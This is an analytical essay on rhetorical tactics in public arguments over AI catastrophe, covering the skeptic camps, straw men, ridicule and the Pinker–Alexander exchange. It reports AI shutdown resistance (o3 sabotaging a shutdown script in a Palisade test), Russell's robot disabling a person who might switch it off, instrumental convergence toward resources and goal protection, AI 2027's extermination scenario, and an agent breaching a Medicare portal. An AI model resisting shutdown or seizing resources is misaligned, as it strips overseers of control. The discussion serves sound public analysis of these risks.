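# Rhetorical Strategies in Skeptical and Alarmed Public Essays on Advanced AI

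## The essays and the tools for reading them

Since about 2000, scientists, programmers, philosophers and journalists have argued in public over whether advanced artificial intelligence could end in catastrophe, in magazines, books, talks and blogs, and lately on social media. Most of their writing is either alarmed or skeptical. In an alarmed essay, the author argues that advanced AI could cause catastrophe or human extinction and that this calls for action now. In a skeptical essay, the author argues that such warnings are wrong, overstated or harmful. A skeptic in this sense may admire AI or think little of it. Writers in both groups ridicule their opponents, cite famous names, question motives, tell stories and quote probabilities, and these tactics are only sometimes justified.

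Nearly all of these texts use three terms. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend.

### The two core cases

The alarmed case starts from the trend that each generation of AI has been more capable than the last. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the psychiatrist and blogger Alexander (2026) sees no good reason to think that progress will stop just short of the human level. Jacob Coxon, who resigned as a researcher at the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, expects that systems will soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power and resources. Alarmed writers then argue that nobody can guarantee what such a system will do. The computer scientist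 Roman Yampolskiy, whose reasoning *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) sets out step by step, likens permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that such control would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more, in a system that keeps rewriting itself. People can repair ordinary software after it fails, but they could not try again after extinction. On the alarmed view, a superintelligence could cause extinction without hating anyone, simply by pursuing goals with no place for humans in them and being better than humans at getting its way. In The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares people with gorillas, fellow primates that now live at the mercy of humans. Coxon explains the race to build such systems by saying that Anthropic's staff understand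 the stakes but trust no one else to act responsibly.

Skeptics doubt almost every link in this chain. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for helping to found modern AI, expects no sudden arrival of a superintelligence. In his account, again as Koçak and colleagues reconstruct it, engineers will build systems about as smart as a cat, fit them with guardrails, and work upward from there. He compares this to the turbojet, which engineers made both better and safer by refining its design over decades, without first writing a general theory of turbojet safety. LeCun argues that the wish to dominate comes from our history as a social species, and that no one has much reason to build it into a machine. If some systems do go rogue, others will fight them, much as spam filters fight spam. The psychologist Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, disputes the starting point of the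 chain. In the passage that Alexander quotes and answers, Pinker denies that intelligence is a single quantity that can grow without limit from animals to people to machines. He describes an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment, however clever it is.

### Three kinds of skeptic

Skeptics agree that the alarm is mistaken, but they agree on little else. In December 2024 the education writer Benjamin Riley objected to a journalist who had sorted AI's critics into two camps, those who think AI is real and dangerous and those who think it is fake. The programmer Willison (2024), who was on Riley's list of critics, counted at least nine groups in it. Three positions matter most for reading essays about catastrophe.

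Some skeptics think AI is weak. In this group, Riley's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (2024) includes cognitive scientists who think language models match patterns well but are poor at reasoning or solving new problems. Many of them thought human-level AI might come by some other route. Others think AI is powerful but governable. Riley's example is the "Princeton School" of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who hold that AI can do real harm but will not kill everyone, and that governments should gather evidence and regulate it as they do other technologies. The remaining skeptics think AI is beneficial and that the harm comes from the warnings about it. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide to the camps from the news agency AFP, names the investor Marc Andreessen as the leading example and describes the group as fundamentally opposed to regulation.

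These positions describe arguments better than they describe people. LeCun, for example, has a low opinion of today's language models and also thinks that future, stronger systems will be controllable. Not every critic of the warnings is mainly concerned with extinction. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, worries about data centers and AI in war.

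It helps to know which kind of skeptic one is reading, because the three positions rest on premises that partly contradict each other, and evidence against one may not weaken the others. For example, Alexander recalls that in 2022 critics pointed to language models that could not add one trophy to two, and that later models do this easily. This progress undermines the case of a skeptic who argues that AI is weak, but Narayanan and Kapoor can accept it without changing their position, and Andreessen can welcome it.

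Alarmed writers use different categories. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, separate "denialists", who dismiss the dangers and focus on the benefits, from "skeptics", who accept some danger but doubt its extent. Their survey is a useful catalogue with many quotations, but they sort the arguments by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", so their classification assumes the arguments are wrong.

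### The widely read texts

The following list gives the texts that come up most often, with their reach where someone recorded it.

- April 2000: Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, warned readers of *Wired* magazine about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Bill Joy was chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. In July Karin (2000), who directed a supercomputing partnership, noted "a lot of buzz" and a CNN segment.
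- 2014: Bostrom published the book *Superintelligence*, the longest and most systematic of the early alarmed texts.
- October 2016: the web developer Maciej Cegłowski answered Bostrom in a talk in Zagreb and put the text on his own site, as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). Ten years on it still finds readers: Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended it in June.
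- April 2017: Kelly (2017), a founding editor of *Wired*, published the skeptical essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. Long Now, a foundation that Kelly co-founded, called it "widely-shared".
- 2023: the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organized an open letter for a six-month pause in the most advanced AI work. By eNCA's account it drew thousands of signatures.
- May 2024: Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI with a post on safety that drew 6.1 million views, a figure from Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.
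- April 2025: the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027*, with Alexander among the authors.
- February 2026: Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic with a warning that reached about 1 million views in two days, by Lichtenberg's count.
- July 2026: more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development.
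- 8 September 2026: Coxon posted a seven-part resignation thread on X. It had over 115 million views the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and over 150 million the day after, according to Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*.
- 14 September 2026: Lennard's essay appeared in *The Intercept*.
- 26 September and 6 October 2026: Pinker declined a public debate with Alexander in an open letter, and Alexander replied with another.
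- 16 October 2026: the skeptical essay by Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, appeared in *Fortune*.
- Autumn 2026: Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, traced the extinction story to the AI industry, for the British magazine *Prospect*.
- 23 November 2026: Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, returned to the subject at length in *Quillette*.

The figures for reach are hard to compare. A view on X means only that the post appeared on someone's screen, and nobody knows how many people read Joy's essay to the end. Reach also does not measure the quality of an argument. Lichtenberg judged Leike's 2024 post nearly identical to Coxon's, but Leike's drew a small fraction of the audience.

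The list does show a change in who writes the alarmed texts. Since 2024, several of the best known have come from people leaving AI companies or still working at them. An insider's warning relies on the writer's standing, but it also invites questions about what the writer or the company has to gain. Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, found that within days critics were calling Coxon's thread a publicity operation.

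### Arguments and their parts

Judging such replies requires a few terms from the study of argument, which a simple example unrelated to AI can introduce. A shopkeeper tells a neighbor, "Don't drink from the old well. There's a pig farm uphill."

This is an argument, a claim with a reason attached. The claim (don't drink) is the conclusion, and the reason (there is a pig farm uphill) is the premise. The conclusion follows only if waste from the farm seeps into the well, and enough of it does so to make a person ill. The shopkeeper mentioned neither. A step that an argument depends on but its author leaves unstated is called an implicit premise. Leaving premises unstated isn't dishonest, since spelling out every step would take too long. But implicit premises are a good place to look for errors, because the speaker may never have examined them.

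Suppose the neighbor answers, "You would say that. You sell bottled water." If the neighbor means that the well must therefore be clean, this is a fallacy, because the farm is uphill regardless of what the shopkeeper sells. A fallacy is reasoning that seems to support its conclusion but doesn't.

If the shopkeeper had not mentioned pigs and had said only, "I had the water tested and it's bad. Trust me," the neighbor would have nothing to go on except the shopkeeper's word, and what the shopkeeper stands to earn would bear directly on how far to trust it. The same reply would then be a fair reason to ask for the laboratory's report, though it still would not show that the water is clean. The first version of the argument rested on a fact that anyone could check by walking up the hill, while this one rests on the shopkeeper's honesty.

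Most rhetorical moves in essays about AI, such as an appeal to experts, an analogy or a remark about someone's income, can be fallacious in one essay and sound in another. Identifying the move is therefore not enough to show that an argument is flawed. Even when an argument is fallacious, its conclusion may be true.

The burden of proof is the duty to give evidence. It usually falls on whoever makes the claim, so here the shopkeeper would pay for a test. But if the neighbor plans to pipe the well into a school, most parents would want the neighbor to show that the water is safe. The burden also depends on what someone proposes to do and how bad a mistake would be.

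Writers on AI use this looseness to place the burden of proof on their opponents. Andreessen puts it on the alarmed by holding that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. Coxon puts it on the companies by asking for "extraordinary confidence" from anyone who would rush through the problem of alignment. Andreessen's argument also needs the premise that extinction by AI is the extraordinary claim. Koçak and colleagues list that premise as implicit, meaning that he relied on it without stating it. An alarmed writer would dispute it and say that it is more surprising to promise to build something smarter than people and stay in charge of it.

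### Where the two sides part

Koçak, Puranam and Truong, who work at business schools, have looked for such premises on a large scale in a study first published in 2025 and revised in September 2026. They used almost every episode of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Its interviews often last two or three hours, and its guests include many of the best-known people on both sides.

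Language models first summarized what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI. Two models then separately identified the guest's conclusions and supporting premises in each summary, and a third model compared the two results and produced a final version. The models gave each premise one of five labels: factual (what is or was so), forecast (what will be so), causal (what leads to what), definitional (what a word covers) or evaluative (what is good or bad). They also marked whether the guest had stated the premise or left it implicit.

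This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk. For 76% of them, the supporting argument contained at least one implicit premise. People often leave premises unstated in conversation, so this isn't a sign of bad reasoning, but it is useful for a reader to know which kinds were left out. Guests stated 95% of their forecasts and 91% of their facts explicitly, but left out about a third of their causal premises and over 40% of their evaluative ones.

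Existential risk accounted for 209 of the conclusions: 87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. They then used the models to check whether one person could hold both conclusions in a pair at once. In 82% of the pairs, one person could not, compared with 37% for conclusions about jobs and 26% for those about AI and human relationships. The researchers also used the models to search the contradictory pairs for premises that could not both be true, and to mark a clash as a root if it would remain after the speakers had settled the others.

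If disagreement fell evenly over everything people say, each type of premise would turn up among the roots about as often as it turns up in the arguments. It doesn't:

| Type of premise | Share of premises in the arguments | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Two-thirds of the root disagreements are about causes and forecasts. Factual claims are the most common kind of claim in the arguments, but they are at the root of only half as many disagreements as their frequency would predict. Values matter less than one would expect from such a heated debate, which is unsurprising because both sides want to avoid extinction. A separate project that brought experts from both sides together for months reached much the same result.

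The models found seven clashes between LeCun's and Yampolskiy's arguments, for example. The three root disagreements were whether AI's abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved systems could undo the damage done by rogue ones, and whether the long record of people finding countermeasures to new technologies applies to a disaster that leaves no survivors. The dispute over turbojets and perpetual motion machines depended on the first of these, so those analogies would matter little once it was settled how fast AI will develop.

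If the same holds for written essays, readers can use it as a rough test. An author who spends most of an essay on the opponents' motives, manners or credentials has probably not reached the premises on which the two sides disagree. Causal premises deserve particular care, since they are the most common source of disagreement and speakers leave a third of them unstated.

All the material comes from one podcast, whose host chooses the guests, and people talking for three hours with a friendly interviewer may reason differently from people writing eight hundred words against a deadline. Language models also did the coding. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, which is somewhat reassuring, but they compared the arguments only with summaries of the interviews, so they could not have caught a summary that distorted what its speaker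 said. They also did not check the later search for conflicts between arguments. Finally, the implicit premises are reconstructions. The models supplied the premises a coherent speaker would have needed, but the actual speaker might have relied on different ones.

Koçak and colleagues identify where LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree, but they do not judge whether any premise is true or any argument sound. They also concede that their scheme has no separate category for disputes over what counts as evidence. This gap matters a good deal for public essays, because many skeptical ones and a fair number of alarmed ones are full of complaints about the other side's grounds for belief, such as Andreessen's objection that predictions of doom are untestable.

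## Straw positions and ridicule

Two writers can find the premise that divides them only if each states the other's position correctly, and public essays on AI often fail to do this. A straw man is a distorted version of an opponent's position, which a critic attacks in place of the real one. Talisse and Aikin (2006), in *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, argued that the fallacy has a second form, in which the critic need not distort anyone's position. As Ribeiro (2008) summarizes them in *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?*, a critic can misrepresent the strength of a particular argument, or of the whole opposition by choosing a weak opponent to answer.

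### Three forms of straw man

In the earlier example, a shopkeeper warned a neighbor about the pig farm above the old well. Suppose the neighbor replies, "So you want the whole village to stop drinking water." The neighbor has distorted the warning into a claim the shopkeeper never made.

Now suppose another villager believes a witch cursed the well. The neighbor can quote this villager accurately, refute the belief, and declare the water clean. The neighbor is attacking a weak man, a real but poor version of a position treated as if it were the best one. If nobody had mentioned witches, the neighbor could still say, "Some people around here think wells are haunted." Scott Aikin and John Casey, in *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), call this a hollow man, because the critic has invented both the view and its holder. They say its usual sign is the phrase "some say," which hides who is supposed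 to hold the view.

Each form has honest uses. In one of Aikin and Casey's examples, a music teacher tells a student that her playing sounds like a tortured cat. The teacher exaggerates only to make her hear the problem. Answering a bad argument first can also clear the way for better ones, especially if many people believe it. According to Aikin and Casey, the critic commits the fallacy by then closing the argument too early or making the opponent look unfit to take part in it. A columnist who refutes a popular bad argument about AI has therefore done something useful, provided the columnist does not then claim that the whole question is settled.

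Readers have trouble spotting these misrepresentations. Aikin and Casey (2017), in *Straw man*, point out that a person can detect one only by knowing the correct version, and most people who read a column about Bostrom have not read Bostrom. The only reliable check is to read the original text.

### What ridicule adds

Ridicule gives an audience a reason to think less of a speaker rather than a reason to reject the speaker's premise. People tend to stop listening to someone they have just laughed at, so few of them notice that the premise went unanswered. A joke is also easier to make than to answer, because speakers who patiently explain why they are not ridiculous usually sound a little foolish.

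Experiments offer some evidence of how rudeness affects readers. Aikin and Casey mention a "Nasty Effect", in which rude comments under an article spoil readers' memory of what it said. The best-known experiment, by Ashley Anderson and colleagues, measured readers' estimates of risk instead. More than a thousand Americans read the same blog post about a new nanotechnology, with either civil or insulting comments underneath. The insults drove their estimates of the risk further apart, depending on their initial attitudes. The insults came from strangers, and a witty essay by a famous author may affect readers differently.

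Some mockery does contain an argument. In 2017 the science fiction writer Ted Chiang suggested that technology executives who fear a ruthless superintelligence are imagining a machine in the image of their own companies. Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), on his earlier blog Slate Star Codex, by applying the same reasoning to physics. In his parody, superstar physicists such as Einstein help science departments suck up the money that should go to the humanities, so they imagine superstars in space that suck up everything around them. This reasoning would explain away black holes, which exist, so a resemblance between a fear and the people who hold it does not show that the fear is mistaken. A defender of Chiang could answer this argument by pointing out that astronomers have independent evidence for black holes.

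In its subtitle, *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026) blames AI companies' "fixation on a coming machine god" for making an ordinary danger worse. The essay claims that companies preoccupied with superintelligence neglect everyday security, and it offers an AI agent's breach of a Medicare portal as the example. That claim may well be right, but the phrase "machine god" adds only the suggestion that the companies' forecast is a religious belief. *Some of All Fears* (Sharp, 2026) is more careful about its target. It calls anxiety about AI rational and applies "absurd and irresponsible" only to ten days of public conversation about it, so a frightened reader can accept the criticism without feeling foolish.

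### The drive to dominate

In September 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and LeCun published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in *Scientific American*. They set out LeCun's argument that the urge to dominate is a product of human evolution, and said that people who fear an AI takeover confuse this urge with intelligence. The biological claim is reasonable, but it answers the alarmed case only if that case depends on AI having an urge to dominate.

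In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to keep running, acquire resources and stop people from changing the goal, because each of these helps it succeed. Bostrom made this idea, which he called instrumental convergence, central to *Superintelligence*. In these main texts of the alarmed side, a machine might hold on to power because power helps it achieve another goal, even if it doesn't value power for its own sake.

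Many people do fear something like the Terminator, and Zador and LeCun could fairly tell them that machines do not inherit animal instincts. But they offered this as an answer to takeover scenarios in general, which made the popular fear a weak man, a real but weak version of the opposing view.

The better argument came later, in a long Facebook discussion. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and coauthor of a standard AI textbook, described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If a person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot can disable that person first, then the best plan for fetching coffee includes disabling the person. The robot needs neither hatred nor a survival instinct to follow this plan. LeCun answered that only extraordinarily stupid engineers would give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. His reply addresses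 Russell's actual premise and raises the worthwhile question of whether engineers can work out which safeguards they need before the machine becomes too capable to correct.

Experiments have since begun to address that question. In 2025, Palisade Research gave OpenAI's model o3 a series of math problems and told it to allow itself to be shut down if ordered. In 7 of 100 runs, it sabotaged the shutdown script anyway. Palisade suggested that training might have rewarded the model for getting around obstacles to its tasks. That would make it more like Russell's robot than like an ambitious animal, though a model that can tamper with a script in a test is still far from being able to resist its owners.

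The older version of the worry is still the popular target. When Pinker debated AI with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in 2022, he mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". Commenters on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* complained that he seemed unaware of the instrumental convergence argument. The question was still current in late November 2026, when Shermer's *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (2026) advertised an interview with Pinker by asking whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power.

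### Paperclips

In a 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns first the Earth and then parts of space into facilities for making them. The goal is deliberately arbitrary, and Bostrom meant the example as an illustration rather than a literal prediction. It illustrates that high intelligence does not guarantee sensible goals, and that even a trivial goal can be dangerous if a powerful machine pursues it without limit.

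Skeptics often treat the paperclip story as a forecast, which makes it absurd and convenient to attack. In the September letter to Alexander, Pinker calls most of the "doomer scenarios" preposterous and lists first the paperclip maximizer "that consumes our bodies as raw materials". But Pinker did not invent the detail about raw materials. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment and probably its most pessimistic well-known writer, remarked in 2008 that an AI need not hate people to use their atoms for something else. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom presents the paperclip factory as one instance of a type of failure that he takes seriously. Alarmed writers who repeat the story because it is vivid have little reason to complain when readers remember the paperclips and forget the type of failure they illustrate.

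Pinker also argued against the scenario in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, calling such stories self-refuting. He said they require engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but moronic enough to give it control of the world without testing it, and a machine clever enough to rearrange matter but too dim to understand what its makers meant. The tone is mocking, but the argument has two premises that an opponent can answer. Opponents usually reply to the premise about the machine that it might understand its makers perfectly and still not care, just as people know that evolution shaped them to have children and still use contraception. The premise about the engineers is harder for alarmed writers to answer. They usually reply that competition makes clever people cut corners, which is a claim about companies and governments and has little to do with the paperclip scenario.

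An early reply by Zach Freitas-Groff, *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018), granted Pinker's worry about wasted resources but pointed out that money spent on AI risk is wasted only if the risk isn't serious, which is the question in dispute. Freitas-Groff also directed readers to a more careful and tempered case for working on AI safety, by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Skeptics still have to answer that case even if they have rebutted the paperclip scenario.

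Torres, a writer on existential risk, made a harsher complaint about the same book. In *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, Torres accused Pinker of attacking "a small village of straw men" and of taking at least two quotations from other scholars completely out of context. These accusations are useful because readers can check them by looking up the quotations. But Torres ended a second attack, in the magazine *Salon*, by inviting readers to look for errors that Pinker had "perhaps intentionally concealed" (quoted in *A Response from Steve Pinker to Salon's Hit Piece on Enlightenment Now*, Why Evolution Is True, 2019). Torres needed more evidence to suggest deceit, since a misquotation only shows carelessness.

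### Air strikes on data centers

On 29 March 2023, *TIME* published Yudkowsky's essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. People who have read nothing else by him often know it only as the essay in which he wanted to bomb data centers.

Yudkowsky's essay proposes that governments shut down the large computing clusters that train advanced AI and cap the computing power anyone may use for training, with no exceptions for their own militaries. They would also make agreements to stop the work from moving abroad and track sales of the specialized chips. He raises airstrikes only after describing these measures, for the case of a country outside the agreement that is building a cluster anyway. Governments should then "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", he wrote, and nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that is what it takes to prevent large training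 runs.

In a June 2023 essay, Andreessen described the alarmed position as "already calling for physical violence". This distorts Yudkowsky's position by leaving out that he was describing what states should be prepared to do to enforce an international ban. Someone who knew only Andreessen's phrase might picture vigilantes or air raids on existing data centers in California, neither of which Yudkowsky had proposed.

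Yudkowsky's defenders sometimes distort his proposal too, making it sound milder by calling it ordinary treaty enforcement. Treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them, and Yudkowsky's example was a country that had not signed. Aikin and Casey call this kind of help an iron man, an improved version of a position that a friendly interpreter substitutes for the original. One problem with an iron man is that it makes accurate critics look unfair, such as those who object that Yudkowsky would risk nuclear war over a data center.

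Even an accurate account of the policy does not show whether the danger is real. The policy might be justified if the danger is as great as Yudkowsky believes, but it is reckless otherwise. A reader can reasonably demand stronger evidence from someone who proposes such a risky policy. But ridiculing the air strikes does not answer his argument earlier in the essay that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence care about people.

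### How alarmed writers treat skeptics

Alarmed writers also have a favorite weak opponent, the skeptic who says that people can just unplug a dangerous machine. Some people do say this. Barack Obama joked in a 2016 interview with *Wired* that somebody should stay close to the power cord. Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* contains a standard reply, that a superintelligent machine would presumably have thought of the plug too. Russell also collects bad arguments by well-informed people under the heading "instantly regrettable remarks". One is that superhuman AI is no cause for worry because calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Readers enjoy the list, and it is fair criticism of people who argue this way, but it doesn't show that other skeptics are wrong.

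The argument that people could just unplug a dangerous AI has a more serious version. An AI system runs on chips and electricity that people provide, through a supply chain that no machine currently controls. A skeptic can argue that this dependence would give people many chances over the years to notice trouble and intervene. To answer this, an alarmed writer has to explain how the dependence would end, not just say that the machine would think of the plug first.

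Another common caricature is the skeptic who denies that AI can improve. Such skeptics exist, and some of their claims have aged badly. But in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes a group of "responsible" skeptics, including Pinker and Narayanan, who accept that AI is improving quickly. They doubt that it will soon automate its own development, far outdo people at virtually every cognitive task and transform the world within a few years. Williams broadly sympathizes with them, but he thinks their best arguments concern the speed and scale of change and do not show that the alarmed are wrong about its direction. He also concedes that the alarmed have often forecast progress better than their critics. An essay that only lists AI's recent achievements does not refute these skeptics, because they already accept that progress.

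The economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee where AI will lead, and that society should go ahead with it. Alexander accused him of reasoning that since the future is completely uncertain, everything will be fine, which is plainly a bad argument. In March 2023, in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links*, Cowen called this "a gross misrepresentation". Alexander had left out Cowen's claims that AI is coming in any case, that China's role is critical, and that people cannot make AI safer until they have seen more of it. With those claims included, Cowen's argument concerns what to do when AI can't be stopped, and doesn't infer safety from ignorance. Alexander was right that uncertainty alone does not make AI safe, but Cowen's conclusion also rested on the claims Alexander left out.

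### Ridicule as a method

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna defend ridicule as a method, while most writers who ridicule their opponents say they are only being frank. Bender and Hanna call it "ridicule as praxis" and use it on their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, and in their 2025 book, *The AI Con*. Both are skeptics who think AI is much weaker than its makers claim and that those claims do harm. They treat predictions of doom and promises of abundance as two versions of the same hype.

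Bender and Hanna use ridicule partly because of how awe gives companies power. Companies profit when the public is in awe of their products, and awe leads people to leave decisions to them. Laughing at an inflated claim shows others that they can question it without a degree in computer science. Mockery also keeps critics' spirits up, and Bender and Hanna describe their podcast as a search for catharsis. In their book, they also tell readers to ask what a system automates, what its inputs and outputs are, how it has been evaluated, and who benefits or suffers from its use. They replace flattering words with deflating ones, such as "synthetic text extruding machine" for a language model.

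The idea of the iron man gives some support to writers who use ridicule. Aikin and Casey hold that treating an unserious argument as a serious one can waste people's time and mislead an audience. If a company claims that its chatbot has a soul because the chatbot said so, a short laugh may be a better response than a long rebuttal.

But this defense of ridicule works only if the argument really is unserious, and laughter can't establish that, because ridicule is equally effective against true claims. Asking Bender and Hanna's questions about evaluation could show that a product does less than its seller claims, and a joke after that would be harmless. Joking first discourages the audience from asking whether the claim might be right.

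Deflating names can also go out of date. "Text extruding machine", for example, implies that there are things the system cannot do. In November 2026 a mathematician working with the AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams says responsible skeptics avoid talk of "stochastic parrots", a phrase Bender helped to coin. Bender and Hanna can reply that a proof does not show that a machine understands anything, or that companies use the machine fairly. Both replies are serious, but neither supports the name's suggestion that the output is worthless.

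People who already distrust technology companies enjoy ridicule and may feel braver for it. It will probably be less persuasive to someone who is frightened by the warnings or finds the products useful, because they will take it to mean that Bender and Hanna think they are stupid.

### Pinker and Alexander

The longest recent quarrel about these habits began on 20 September 2026, when Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and challenged him to a public debate. Pinker's first letter, on 26 September, began with a joke about duels and an apology for any unintended offense. He declined the debate, calling such events "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool" and saying they reward clever insults. He wrote that he had taken part in only one, and that Malcolm Gladwell had opened it by calling Pinker's hair effeminate.

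Pinker then stood by "preposterous" as a description of most doomer scenarios, but said that he had never called Alexander names and that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. The distinction is sound, but it does not answer the whole accusation. Alexander had complained that Pinker says, or helps to spread other people saying, that the alarmed are afraid only because they are men, that their unconventional lives make them untrustworthy, and that everyone should laugh them out of the room. Those remarks attack people as a group, even if Pinker never insulted Alexander individually. A reader would have to go through Pinker's posts to settle the charge.

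Ridiculing an idea also reflects on the person who holds it more than Pinker suggests. Alexander has defended these ideas for more than a decade, so calling them preposterous implies that he has missed something obvious and calls his competence into question. Writers can't always avoid this, because some ideas are preposterous, but they can give reasons, as Pinker does with four arguments in his letter.

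Alexander answered on 6 October. He began by joking at his own expense about the many podcasters who had offered to host the debate. He then called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and admitted that he had not proposed a debate to find the truth. He had wanted to read Pinker's words back to him on a stage, ask "Really? *Really?*" after each sentence and watch him squirm. By his own description, this is ridicule aimed at a person. But he at least kept it separate from the arguments, which he promised to answer before attacking Pinker's honor.

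Alexander had once recommended a different standard. In a passage from *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out* that Pablo Stafforini's page *Steven Pinker* reproduces, he told readers who had lost respect for Pinker over AI not to think in terms of respect. He called Pinker "a black box who occasionally spits out ideas" and said readers should take the good ones and discard the rest. By that rule, Pinker's honor is irrelevant to whether AI is dangerous. Alexander's complaint in 2026, however, was about how Pinker had treated other people, so he had to discuss Pinker himself.

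Alexander is usually more disciplined when he mocks a theory. A week later, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) called the supposed plots behind AI companies' warnings "incredibly dumb". The phrase is rude, but it is the last of three reasons he gives for rejecting them, and a reader who dislikes it can still check the other two.

In the first of his four arguments, Pinker denied that intelligence is a single quantity. He wrote that doomers imagine it rising to a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience". Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will surpass humans. That argument doesn't require omniscience, so Pinker had made his opponent's claim larger and easier to attack.

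Alexander treated Pinker similarly. He wrote that at each new generation of GPT, Pinker seemed to think it implausible that AI would get more intelligent than it already was. He cited old statements as evidence, and some of Pinker's forecasts have turned out to be wrong. But in the letter Pinker argues that intelligence is uneven and depends on observation and experiment, which is compatible with expecting next year's model to be better.

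Alexander used the general factor, or *g*, to support the claim that intelligence is one quantity. Psychologists use *g* to describe the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. Alexander noted that Pinker himself had written ably about *g* in humans. He cited studies that found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds, and observed that the AI models best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events.

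This is good evidence that "more intelligent" means something when applied to machines, but weaker evidence about how capable they will become. Abilities could rise together across AI models because each new model is larger and has more training data of every kind, and the correlation does not show how far the rise will continue. It also does not address Pinker's point about experiments. A machine that is far better than people at every test might still have to wait months for the result of a drug trial. An alarmed writer can reply that a machine may need few new experiments to be dangerous, and the two would then be discussing a causal premise they disagree about.

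In the LessWrong copy of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, Aaronson recalls that in 2022 Pinker and his allies were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. In that debate Pinker compared "superintelligence" to "superpower". He argued that one can define a superpower as flight, X-ray vision and great strength, but putting them under one word does not make them a single thing that could exist. The comparison is funny and has a point. The general factor also came up in an email exchange with Pinker that Richard Hanania published as *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*.

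On 23 November, Pinker replied at much greater length and used Alexander's taunt, "Really? Really?", as his first heading. He opened with the passage in *AI 2027* where an AI exterminates humanity by releasing biological weapons and sending drones after the survivors. This was a fairer target than the paperclips, because Alexander had helped write *AI 2027* and had published it as a forecast. Pinker also made clear that he was quoting the "race" ending, one of two. He still invited readers to laugh by quoting a verse from Tom Lehrer's comic song about nuclear war.

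Four days later, the writer Hollis Robbins judged the exchange in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) is a hostile satire, but it shows both men failing to separate ideas from the people who hold them. By its account, Pinker called concern for the suffering of machines "depraved", and Alexander compared those who doubt such suffering to surgeons who once operated on infants without anesthesia. Both remarks are about opponents' character, though Alexander's at least includes the argument that confident experts have been wrong about pain before.

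Robbins also found more agreement than either man's tone suggests. Both think that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it, though Robbins also reports that Alexander would accept a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if alignment research fails. In the letters, Alexander also agrees that staged debates are bad for finding the truth and that progress in AI will level off eventually.

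On Robbins's account, one remaining disagreement is about control. Pinker regards the machines' dependence on humans for chips and electricity as insurance against catastrophe, while Alexander expects people to hand that control to the machines. It could help to know how much authority companies and governments already give AI systems over power grids, factories and computer networks, and how easily they can take it back.

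## Appeals to expert authority

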